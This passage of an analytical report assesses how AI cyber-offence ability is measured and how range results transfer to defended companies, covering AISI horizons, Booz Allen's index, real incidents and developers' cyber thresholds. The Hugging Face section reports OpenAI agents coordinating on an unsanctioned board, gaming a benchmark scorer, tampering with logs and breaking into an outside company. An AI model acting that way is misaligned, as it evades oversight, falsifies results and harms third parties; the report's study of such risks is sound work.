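where α reflects the model's ability and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 50% makes the left side zero, so the 50% horizon is 2 to the power α/β. For 80%, the left side is about 1.39, so the horizon is shorter by a factor of 2 to the power 1.39/β. With a β of 0.7, for example, the 80% horizon would be about a quarter of the 50% horizon. Anyone comparing two published horizons should check that they use the same percentage.

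AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 2.5 million tokens per task, had an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes. This means the model would succeed four times out of five on tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes, if they are like the ones in AISI's suite. The time the model itself takes is not part of the calculation.

### Doubling times

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the longest cyber tasks frontier models could complete were doubling in length every eight months. In February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. A horizon that starts at H and doubles every d months will reach H × 2^(m/d) after m months. Starting from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes, the two estimates lead to very different projections:

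| Doubling time | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 45 minutes | about 2 hours |
| 4.7 months | 94 minutes | about 9 hours |

AISI warns that the curve it fitted is "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law". The second estimate came only three months after the first, yet it gives a horizon twice as long as the first does after one year and more than four times as long after two. Leaving out any single model moved the 4.7-month figure only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, but that check did not cover the models that came next. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both did much better than the trend, and in May 2026 AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

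It also could not measure their horizons well. Finding where success falls to 80% requires tasks hard enough for the model to fail, but the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint never failed AISI's longest tasks. To estimate its uncertainty interval, AISI redraws tasks and runs at random from its data 1,000 times and refits the curve each time. When there are almost no failures on long tasks, many of the redrawn sets fit an extremely long horizon, so the upper end of the interval becomes very high.

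AISI found that without the 2.5-million-token cap, success rates were too high to calculate a time horizon. The horizon therefore partly measures how efficiently a model uses tokens.

The later AISI study of budgets found that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated 80% horizon of the best models at the time from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. The faster trend projects a horizon of 94 minutes for September 2026, a year after Sonnet 4.5's release. Models passed that level earlier, even with the smaller budget. The 14-hour estimate is less certain because it probably relies on extending the curve beyond the data. AISI's longest task two months before the study took an expert only 12 hours.

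The token budget also affects the estimated pace of progress. For models released over the previous year, AISI found that the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. An increase of that size would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about 2.9 months. Newer models gain more from additional tokens, so a low cap understates their ability more than it does that of older models. Newer models still did worse than older ones on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

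AISI had listed no newer study of cyber time horizons on its blog by the end of October. Other estimates of the pace broadly agree. Peters (2025) adapted METR's method to cyber tasks in June 2025 and found a doubling time of about five months. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, that involved ten professional security experts. The study found doubling times of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024.

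The horizons themselves agree much less well. Peters put the best models of mid-2025 at 6 minutes, and Lyptus put Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, released in February 2026, at about 3 hours, both at 50% success. Going from 6 minutes to 3 hours takes nearly five doublings, which would take more than two years at Lyptus's pace, but the models were less than a year apart. The two studies were evidently not measuring on the same scale, so readers can compare horizons only within each study. The scales may differ because the studies used different tasks or different ways of estimating human times. Peters also gave models only one attempt at each task.

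Increasing the time horizon by the same factor may not always mean the same gain in ability either. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data on 228 software tasks and 26 AI models. They estimated how hard each task was for the models and plotted this against the time people took. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

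Nobody has shown that hacking tasks have the same flat stretch. If they do, much of the first doubling from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes would have required little new ability, and the later doublings would be more impressive. The finding makes the rapid growth of the horizons harder to interpret, but it does not cast doubt on the growth itself, which Nguyen and Fithian accept.

### The Cyber Weapon Index

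A composite score combines several measurements into one number. Booz Allen, a US consultancy and defence contractor, publishes one called the Cyber Weapon Index. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) introduced it with scores for 18 models. The index is the average of a Vulnerability Research Score and a Kill Chain Attainment Score, each apparently out of 100:

index = (vulnerability research + attack progress) / 2

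For the vulnerability score, a model has to find flaws in two compiled programs without their source code. One is a small program with a planted flaw, and the other is a large, real software library with a previously unreported flaw. The attack score depends on how far the model gets through seven stages of an intrusion, from reconnaissance to administrative control of a company-style network. Booz Allen runs the attack both with and without a stolen login.

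The firm checks each result against network traffic, security logs, intrusion sensors and the record of the model's commands. This is a strength because a model gets no credit for claiming to have captured a machine it never reached. A check against logs is also harder to pass with a shortcut than one that looks only for a hidden string.

The index's 28 October 2026 update covered 30 models, and Booz Allen (2026) ranked Claude Opus 5 first. Opus 5 gained full administrative control in every attempt, with and without the stolen login, and set a new record for finding flaws. American models took nine of the top ten places. The best Chinese model, GLM-5.3-Flash, came seventh. Its attack score was 70, up from the previous Chinese high of 47 but below the US high of 86.

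The high was 86 even though Opus 5 reached the final stage every time, so the score must depend on something besides the last stage a model reaches. Booz Allen's description of its method doesn't explain what. The first report is also puzzling, since it claims that models of all kinds scored near the maximum on the planted flaw, but eight of the 18 have a vulnerability score of zero.

Averaging also loses information. Take two hypothetical models:

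| Hypothetical model | Vulnerability research | Attack progress | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 30 | 60 |
| Model B | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Model A is excellent at finding flaws but doesn't get far inside a network, so it would probably be the greater concern for a company that makes software. Model B would be the greater concern for a company whose staff often lose their passwords and whose internal controls are weak. The tie also depends on weighting the two scores equally. A would lead by 72 to 60 if vulnerability research counted for 70%, and B would lead by 60 to 48 if attack progress counted for 70%.

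Booz Allen's first table contains a real pair like this, Muse Spark 1.1 and Kimi K3, which both had an index of 38. Muse Spark scored 20 for vulnerability research and 56 for attack progress, and gained control of the network in at least some attempts. Kimi K3 scored 38 on both and got only as far as moving between machines. The next model, GLM-5.2, had an index of 37, although it also gained control of the network. Booz Allen repeated its tests but doesn't say how many times or give confidence intervals, so a difference of a point or two should not count for much.

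An average can also hide a skill that isn't improving. Irregular reports its three single-skill results separately. The average of the three rose from about 77% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 84% for GPT-6 Astra, even though evasion barely changed.

Refusals make the index harder to interpret. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 refused to carry out attacks where Booz Allen had no privileged account with the provider. If a refusal counts as no progress, a model that scores 80 for vulnerability research but refuses to attack would have an index of 40, the same as a model of middling ability that doesn't refuse. The index would then measure the provider's safeguards and the tester's access as well as the model's skill.

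Booz Allen also tests the models without a scaffold, to compare the models themselves. It says this understates what an attacker could do. When it gave a Claude Sonnet model a scaffold built for hacking, the model rivalled Claude Mythos. Without a scaffold, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 13 on the index and Mythos scored 80. So the index is better for ranking bare models than for estimating the threat from a criminal who has spent a few weeks building tools.

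The firm has a commercial interest in how people read these scores, because it sells security services to government and industry. In its report, it calls for binding deadlines for critical infrastructure to prove it can withstand AI attacks. It also urges organisations to adopt AI-run defences and "counter-AI" techniques such as deception. It says these techniques cut attackers' success by more than 95% in its own testing, but doesn't give the test's design or number of runs. The log-based results deserve more trust than the sales case built on them, because attacks scored only if they left a trace in the network's records.

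## From test networks to defended companies

In Booz Allen's tests, a model gets credit for an attack only if the attack leaves a trace in the network's records. In a company, a defender who read the same trace in time could stop the attack. AISI's published ranges have had nobody in that role, so it is hard to infer from a high score how well a model would do against a company with defenders.

### Hardened and defended

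A hardened network has been patched and configured by its owner to resist attack. A defended network has tools and people that watch for attacks and respond to them. Hardening reduces the number of ways through a network, and defence limits how long an intruder has to find one. A company can have either without the other. For example, a small manufacturer may install every update within a day but have nobody monitoring its network overnight. A hospital may pay for round-the-clock monitoring of machines that are too old to update.

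An exercise with human attackers illustrates the difference. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) describes how the US cybersecurity agency CISA sent its red team against a government services body and a water company at the same time. In one organisation, staff caught the first malicious program and disconnected each infected computer within 20 minutes, in one case within two. In the other, staff missed the real alerts among thousands of false ones and nobody responded, which the attackers confirmed by reading the security team's email. Only the first organisation defended its network during the attack, but in both, the red team took over the system that controls Windows accounts and permissions and reached the systems that the organisation had named as its most sensitive.

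AISI's range, The Last Ones, is neither hardened nor defended, so AISI limited its claim about Claude Mythos Preview to small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems. In May, AISI repeated that its evidence did not show how models would perform against defended systems, Help Net Security reported. AISI planned harder ranges with endpoint detection (software on each machine that looks for malicious behaviour), monitoring and incident response.

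AISI carried out part of that plan with Zero Energy, the range it reported on in December. It simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Thesis9 reports that AISI followed many standard defensive practices in building it, including threat modelling and an expert review of the security design. The range has automated security controls but no team that watches the network and responds. AISI acknowledges that the test can't show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or do real damage on a live network.

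Some other published results involve defences but don't isolate their effect. A few of the Fudan University ranges have active defences, but each model's overall score averages these with undefended ranges. Booz Allen's 95% figure for deception and similar techniques is the right kind of measurement, but outsiders can't check it. A better experiment would be to run the same model on the same network with and without defenders. If the model succeeded in all twelve runs without defenders but only four of twelve with them, a company would have some idea of how much its monitoring helps.

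### What the inference assumes

It is tempting to argue that because a model took over a test network, it could take over a real company. For that to follow, six more things have to be true:

- An attacker can get the model to the position where the test began.
- The company has flaws that the model can find and use.
- The model can find its way through a network that is larger and less orderly than the range.
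- Nobody detects the model and stops it before it finishes.
- Being noticed costs the attacker so little that they can keep trying.
- The attacker can use a model as capable as the one in the test.

If each of these conditions held 80% of the time, independently of the others, all six would hold only about a quarter of the time (0.8⁶). But attackers choose their targets, and among millions of companies there are very probably some where all six hold. This supports the claim that a model could take over some real company. No range can show that it could take over a particular company, because a range can't establish that the conditions hold there.

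### Starting access

AISI's office ranges begin inside the network, so they don't test whether a model can get past a company's outer defences. In Zero Energy, a configuration mistake gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. The models had no login credentials, but AISI describes their position as "assumed compromise", as if an attacker already had a foothold. In the next version, AISI will test attacks that start outside the network separately from those that start inside it.

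Skipping the first stage is less of a flaw than it may seem, because attackers usually get in eventually. Staff open convincing emails, and suppliers have their own weaknesses. In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral said that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*). The agents reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and internal messages through flaws in third-party administration and sales software, according to Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026), which relays a *Washington Post* story.

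Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion and said that it did not affect source code, model weights or users' conversations with Claude. The company said that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it blocked the access the same day. It also says that Cathedral exaggerated the implications for national security and broke the rules of Anthropic's bug-bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for reporting flaws. Cathedral says it followed research standards.

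Each company has a reputation at stake, so the facts they agree on deserve the most weight. AI agents got into the business systems of a company with strong reasons to protect itself, without first being given a foothold. They came in through suppliers' software, which a test of the company's own code would have missed. The case does not show whether agents could reach what Anthropic guards most closely, since they may not have tried.

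### Flaws to find

AISI built a route for attackers through The Last Ones, which makes it unlike a real company's network, such as a bank's. This is much less of a problem with Zero Energy, where AISI planted no route and the two Astra models found their own. Thesis9 reports that the models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. However, AISI still designed the range, and five months of careful work don't guarantee that its security matches that of a large company with a mature security programme.

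The UK government has also used AI to look for flaws in its own software. *AI uncovers 1,300 flaws in UK government cyber defences* (Chapman, 2026) describes Project Dromos, in which the Government Cyber Unit ran two pilots across 18 departments. AI tools examined 548 code repositories, where developers store a program's source code, and produced 1,352 findings. One flaw might have let an outside attacker run malicious code on a government digital service. The government says it fixed all the critical flaws and has no evidence that anyone exploited any of the flaws found.

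The total can't serve as a measure of danger, because the government has not broken it down by severity or department. A smaller exercise at AISI suggests that raw counts can also overstate the danger. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how AISI staff asked models to review the source code of their own research platform. This method produced more reports of serious problems than any other they tried. An engineer who knew the code then found that many of the problems were less serious than the model had suggested, or that an attacker could not exploit them in practice. In some cases, AISI had accepted the weakness deliberately, and in others a protection elsewhere in the code already dealt with it. The method was the easiest to start but needed the most human work, because sorting the reports took so much of the best engineers' time.

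The government trial is good evidence that large organisations have flaws that AI can find. However, its tools could read the source code, which most outside attackers can't do when the software is private. The trial also did not test attacks on the live services, where other protections might have blocked an attack or staff might have noticed it. The number of flaws found doesn't show how hard a company is to break into, because a company with hundreds could still resist attack, and a single flaw could be disastrous.

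### Size and disorder

Real networks are usually much larger than ranges, and nobody designed them as a whole. They include cloud services, systems inherited from acquired companies and thousands of people doing unpredictable things. Zero Energy has no cloud systems or real users. In the Fudan tests, agents wasted a lot of effort on machines that led nowhere, and a real company has far more of those. But disorder also helps attackers, because every forgotten account or half-finished migration is a possible way through. A larger network therefore has more routes as well as more dead ends, and it isn't obvious in advance which effect is stronger.

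AISI's cloud exercise gives some evidence from a system that people use for real work. Over two weeks, its staff tested several frontier models on a staging copy of the research platform, which had the same defences as the live version but no real data. The models started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach information that a researcher should not see. Several found and exploited critical flaws that AISI had not known about. The most serious attack route had five independent steps and led to other users' work and data. AISI's engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

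One model found this route for less than £150 in tokens, and the whole project used less than £1,000. Taking over Zero Energy cost similar amounts, with the median successful run at about $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At these prices, a network's size protects it only if the extra machines make an attack many times more expensive.

AISI employs people who understand these attacks unusually well, so its platform was probably no easier to attack than an average company's. The exercise shows that a competent organisation can overlook an attack route that a model can find using few resources. However, the exercise started with an insider's access and covered one platform rather than a company with offices, suppliers and old equipment.

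### Detection and response

The inference from ranges to companies is weakest on detection, because a model tested without defenders never has to finish before one catches it. In AISI's cloud exercise, one basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agents' activity as a security event, while a more advanced system correctly flagged some of the aggressive behaviour as anomalous. A company that buys monitoring can therefore still miss an agent's activity, depending on which system it bought. The exercise did not measure how soon staff would have read an alert and shut the agent out.

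How much an AI attacker gains from its speed depends on how much noise it makes. Suppose that in every hour of an attack, defenders have the same chance h of noticing it and stopping it. An attack that needs T hours then finishes with probability

(1 − h)ᵀ

The table compares an attack that takes 5 hours with one that takes 20. Five hours is about the length of GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run on Zero Energy, and 20 hours is AISI's estimate of how long a human expert would take on The Last Ones. The networks are different, so the comparison is only an illustration.

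| Chance per hour that defenders stop the attack | 5-hour attack finishes | 20-hour attack finishes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 36% |
| 20% | 33% | 1% |
| 40% | 8% | less than 0.01% |

Against defenders with a 20% chance per hour of stopping an attack, the faster attacker does far better. But if the fast agent is so noisy that defenders have a 40% chance per hour of stopping it, and only a 5% chance against a careful human, the human is more than four times as likely to finish. Published tests report AI agents' success rates and running times, but almost nothing that would help estimate h. The closest evidence comes from Irregular's evasion tasks, on which GPT-6 Astra averaged 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%.

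### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 agents working inside OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models and data. Both companies have published accounts of the attack, which makes the case unusually informative.

According to The Decoder, OpenAI reported that its internal frontier agents had broken in on their own to steal the solutions to a cybersecurity benchmark. An outside team then spent six days at OpenAI investigating independently. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe how the agents used a shared message board to coordinate a hack lasting several days. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt, from the research organisation Redwood Research, was a contractor for METR.

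Greenblatt (2026) summarised their findings in a post of the same title. OpenAI had put about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes, and between 7 and 13 July they used an unsanctioned message board. The agents were working on ExploitGym, the set of exploit tasks on which OpenAI later scored Astra. Within four hours they had developed a cheat that worked on all of it. They then spent days trying to make the scorer accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. According to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026), roughly 700 agents took part in the attack. Unlike OpenAI, the investigators thought the agents were mainly after information about how the evaluation was scored, rather than the answers.

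Hugging Face, the victim, reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials that the company's services used. Some of the stolen credentials were for cloud systems, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). The company found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the models and datasets it hosts for the public. When it published its disclosure, it was still checking whether the intruder had reached partner or customer data.

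Hugging Face had a working defence. SecurityBrief UK reports that the company uses a language model to sort signals from its security tools, and that it noticed the intrusion when several of those signals fitted together. Staff then used other AI agents to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. According to the disclosure published on Thursday 16 July, the company detected the intrusion earlier that week. ThreatCluster's *AI-Driven Intrusion at Hugging Face*, an automated summary of the forensic analysis, dates the start of the attack to 9 July. If that is right, the intruders had several days before anyone stopped them.

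This is strong evidence that range results matter even though real companies have defenders. Hugging Face, a technically skilled company with AI-assisted monitoring, lost credentials and internal data to agents that no human was directing. The case also shows what defence can achieve, since Hugging Face caught the intrusion and found no sign of damage to its public products. It is weaker evidence of what a criminal could do to a bank, because few criminals can run hundreds of coordinated agents on a leading laboratory's models and computers, and Hugging Face's business gave the agents an unusual reason to attack it. However, OpenAI says the agents did not use GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model it has tested since.

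Other agents reached outside systems that summer with much less effort. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all did so during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. These cases are further evidence that real organisations leave simple weaknesses open, but they provide little evidence about companies that don't.

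### The cost of being noticed

On The Last Ones, a model loses nothing by setting off an alarm. In a company, an alarm may lead staff to reset passwords, isolate machines and fix the flaw, so the next attempt is harder. The usual formula for repeated attempts ignores this. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and each failure has a probability q of getting the attacker locked out for good, the chance of succeeding eventually is

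p / (1 − (1 − p)(1 − q))

An attacker with a 30% chance of success per attempt and no risk of a lockout is certain to succeed eventually if they keep trying. If half of all failures lead to a lockout, the chance of eventual success falls to 46%. If every failure does, it falls to 30%. A company with modest hardening but quick, thorough responses can therefore deny an attacker most of the benefit of retrying.

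However, an attacker locked out of one company can move on to the next. Criminals in another country may have little to fear from being noticed, and at a few hundred dollars a run they can afford to have some runs detected. A spy who wants a particular company's research has much more to lose, because no other target will do and they may lose access that took months to gain. The premise that being noticed does an attacker little harm is therefore fairly safe for ordinary crime but doubtful for targeted espionage.

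### The model that an attacker can use

AISI switched off the cyber safeguards when it tested the Astra models on Zero Energy, so the public version is less useful to an attacker than the one AISI tested. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter limits on high-risk cyber help and reserves a more permissive version for approved security users. When it described Astra's development, OpenAI reported that in its tests of attempts to get around its models' refusals, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests for disallowed cyber help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%.

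If each try had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, an attacker who could keep rewording a request would need about twelve tries on average. A long attack needs the model to comply with many requests, and OpenAI applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers high-risk. Refusals can therefore make the public model a poor tool for an intrusion even if some requests succeed.

The stronger reply is that attackers can use other models. Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed model on cyber tasks, and anyone who downloads one can run it without outside monitoring. Safeguards on the closed model mostly delay attackers by those months, which helps only if companies use the time to fix security weaknesses.

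Safeguards can also hinder the victims of an attack. Axios reports that when Hugging Face began analysing the attack, safeguards on the frontier models it tried blocked some of the work on malware and incident response. The company switched to a model from the GLM family, whose developer also makes the open-weight GLM-5.2. A company that expects to use AI during an incident should check beforehand that its chosen model will do this work.

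### Attacks by criminals and governments

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it attributed to the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people making a handful of important decisions. The model also made mistakes, such as reporting credentials that did not work.

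Outside researchers questioned how autonomous the campaign was, partly because Anthropic had released little checkable technical evidence. The percentage is also hard to interpret. If an agent takes 1,000 actions and people make five decisions, AI has done 99.5% of the work by count, but the attack might have failed without those five decisions. The campaign would not count as an end-to-end completion on a cyber range, where no human help is allowed. It did show that a capable group found the agent useful against real targets, and that most of those targets withstood attacks that used a 2025 model.

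The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that advised AISI on Zero Energy, said on 24 November 2026 that it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers use agent software that security professionals originally built for authorised testing, and run it with cheap open models or with model access bought from illegal resellers. One such program, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

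The NCSC found that these agents work faster and more thoroughly than people without such tools, and cost little to run. But they exploit weaknesses that were already well known, and they are noisy and easy to detect. The agency thinks that established good practice could have prevented nearly everything it has seen. This is fairly reassuring for a well-defended company, but the agency can count only the attacks that somebody noticed. AI attacks may seem noisy partly because quiet, successful ones go undetected.

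Other statements from the autumn seem to conflict with the November warning. In early November, experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the surge in newly discovered flaws, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Both can be true if attackers are using AI for intrusions they would have attempted anyway. It is also difficult to tell whether attackers used AI. After an attack affected the Department for Work and Pensions in late November, officials took systems offline as a precaution, and Chapman reports only indications that the attackers may have used AI tools.

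These reports also lag behind the models. Criminals who use cheap open models in November have roughly the abilities that the best closed models had in the spring or early summer, before Astra. The NCSC looked further ahead in its response to Zero Energy, calling the result a significant step up in capability and advising companies to expose fewer systems to the internet and install updates within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

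A well-defended company would most like to know what share of AI-run attacks succeed against companies like itself, but none of these cases shows that. Intrusions become public mainly when they work. A company whose staff cut off an agent after ten minutes may never learn that the intruder was an agent, and has little reason to announce the attack. Anthropic's 2025 report is a partial exception, because it gave an approximate number of targets as well as successes. Incident-response firms, and insurers that see claims from many companies, are better placed than any test laboratory to collect such figures.

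## When developers call a model's cyber ability dangerous

A developer has to decide how to protect a new model before insurers can count break-ins, so it judges from tests, often while it is still training the model. Most developers have therefore written capability thresholds into their safety policies. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which the developer must add protections before it uses or releases a model.

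Developers base their thresholds on capability as a compromise between training compute and risk. The Frontier Model Forum points out that the computing power used in training is easier to measure, but more of it doesn't always make a model more dangerous. Risk is what developers ultimately care about, but it is hard to estimate reliably.

### OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a High model removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets". OpenAI commits not to release such a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it, because it could cause harm from inside the laboratory.

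A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find new flaws of every severity and build working exploits for them "in many hardened real-world critical systems", without human intervention. The second is that, given only a broad goal, it can devise "novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" and carry them out from beginning to end.

A model that produced working exploits for browsers, phones and servers could meet the exploit condition without attacking a network. A model told to steal a company's designs would meet the attack condition if it devised its own way through a hardened network, even by using stolen passwords and badly configured machines instead of zero-days.

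### From "cannot rule out" to release

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, an unreleased model. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of evaluations and expert assessments. OpenAI did not claim that Astra met the Critical threshold, but it acted at once. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* suggested that no leading laboratory had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns before.

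OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. The company's largest planned run was still on hold. It is hard to know how much of this slowdown was due to the threshold, because the Hugging Face break-in had already forced OpenAI to tighten its security. The new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitored. If it flagged a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expected staff to pause the work unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

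OpenAI restarted a large training run on 28 August and designated Astra as Critical on 1 September. In the same announcement, it judged its safeguards sufficient for release. It released the model two days later, 27 days after the first warning. OpenAI can therefore release a Critical model under a higher standard of protection, and OpenAI itself decides when it has met that standard.

### OpenAI's evidence

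OpenAI uses benchmarks to argue that Astra is far more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had classed as High. It also uses expert-led tests to argue that Astra can break hardened products without expert guidance. It concludes that Astra meets the threshold, but doesn't specify which condition.

The benchmark results support the comparison with Sol but can't settle the classification. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench may partly reflect recall of known flaws. Recall is much less of a problem on Sandbox Bench, an internal test that OpenAI describes in the system card, because all but one of its flaws were zero-days. The targets resemble software that OpenAI uses internally to run code, read files and control outgoing network traffic. Astra broke 10 of the 22 targets and Sol broke one. OpenAI treats this kind of software as a first layer, with stronger containment behind it, so these results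 are weak evidence of how either model would perform against hardened systems.

The case therefore depends mainly on the expert-led tests. OpenAI's security experts gave Astra a goal, the target's source code and ordinary research tools. They could supervise for safety and check the results, but they couldn't offer ideas or steer the model away from dead ends. Human experts normally give an AI agent both kinds of help, which makes it difficult to tell whose skill produced the exploit.

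In the browser test, Astra combined several new flaws into an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a web page file. It succeeded first against a version that lacked some protections, then against the official release. In the operating-system test, it went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control of the machine within 12 hours. An attacker could use this exploit only if they were already running code on the machine. OpenAI's announcement describes this exploit as a chain of several flaws, while the system card mentions several discoveries but only one flaw in the finished exploit.

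### "Many", "hardened" and "without human intervention"

These results are impressive, but the exploit condition requires success in many hardened systems, and OpenAI describes success in two. Even if those two were a random sample of hardened products, two successes out of two would be consistent with a true success rate as low as 16% (exact 95% confidence interval). They probably weren't a random sample, and OpenAI doesn't report whether Astra failed against any others.

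OpenAI's wording also allows "many" to refer to machines instead of products. One exploit for a popular browser might work on millions of computers, and an attacker would care more about that than about how many products the model could break. On this reading, the two tests come much closer to meeting the condition.

"Hardened" is no more precise. It can describe a browser with its normal protections and the latest updates, or one that a security team has protected further by switching off risky features or isolating it from the rest of the machine. OpenAI withheld the product names and detailed configurations to protect users who had not yet installed fixes. That is a good reason, but without those details outsiders cannot judge how strong the protections were. The products' maintainers, who received reports of the flaws, are in a better position to check.

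A smaller problem concerns the words "without human intervention". The experts, not Astra, discovered that its first browser exploit worked only against a weaker version, and they asked for a second attempt. Their request contained little technical help, but an unsupervised model might have stopped after the first exploit. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) paraphrases the threshold as finding and exploiting flaws "without a person guiding each step", which is easier to satisfy than the original wording.

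The expert-led tests provide much less support for the attack condition, because neither involved a whole network. AISI's later result on Zero Energy is more relevant, though nobody was defending that range.

Read strictly, the published evidence doesn't prove that Astra is Critical, but the designation was still a reasonable decision. If Astra isn't Critical, the designation causes some delay and extra friction for users. Wrongly classing a Critical model as High could have left a model able to attack real systems with weaker protections.

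### Irregular's verdict

Irregular concluded that offensive use of Astra could pose meaningful risk to real-world systems. It added that the abilities it had seen "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". OpenAI included this finding in its system card.

OpenAI's and Irregular's findings are compatible. OpenAI saw Astra break two particular products under more generous conditions than Irregular's, and a failure against Irregular's targets doesn't disprove that.

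But Irregular's result counts against a broad reading of "many". If its fully hardened targets were the seven Elite challenges, Astra failed on all of them and probably could not break most such targets under Irregular's conditions. Either Astra needs something like the resources OpenAI gave it, or Irregular's hardest targets were harder than OpenAI's browser and kernel, or both.

### Anthropic's and Google's policies

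The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, has no cyber threshold, so a model with Astra's abilities would not cross one. Its four thresholds cover known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, AI systems that could sabotage high-stakes work, and automated research. In January, the Frontier Model Forum still listed "Cyber Operations" among Anthropic's thresholds, including the discovery of new zero-day exploit chains. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February.

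Anthropic does describe how it assesses and mitigates cyber offence in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published to comply with a California law. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* also names cyber as one of four catastrophic risks that regulation should address. In April, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview even though the Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this, according to a passage of the system card quoted in the LessWrong discussion *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier*. Another LessWrong post, *Claude Mythos*, suggests that leaving cyber out of that policy as a major category may have been a mistake. The Mythos case gives some support to both sides. Anthropic acted cautiously without a threshold, but a reader of the policy could not have predicted this and has no stated standard for judging when Anthropic should do so again.

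Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, has a single cyber threshold, "Cyber uplift level 1". A model reaches it by helping with high-impact attacks enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Unlike OpenAI's Critical level, Google's threshold doesn't depend on the targets being hardened. A model that helped thousands of unskilled criminals attack badly protected hospitals could reach it without reaching OpenAI's Critical level.

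Google also sets "alert thresholds" below the main threshold, to warn that a model may cross the main one before the next full assessment. Once a model crosses it, Google prepares a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before releasing the model outside the company. Google doesn't require a safety case for internal use or further development, whereas OpenAI requires safeguards at both stages for a Critical model. Google recommends protecting the model's weights from well-resourced criminal groups and insiders. It thinks stronger protection against theft would probably slow innovation more than the added security would justify, partly because automated defences may improve.

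| Developer | Cyber threshold in its main safety policy | What reaching it requires | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High and Critical | Safeguards before release, and also during development at Critical | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group |
| Anthropic | None | Not applicable, though a separate framework covers cyber | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide on overall risk |
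| Google | Cyber uplift level 1 | A safety case before external release, and security for the model's weights | An internal governance body |

Google may take competitors into account when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. If another public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, releasing Google's model adds less danger. This reasoning is sound for a single release, but two developers could each use the other's model to justify releasing their own. When this kind of argument plays a major role, Anthropic requires explicit approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company.

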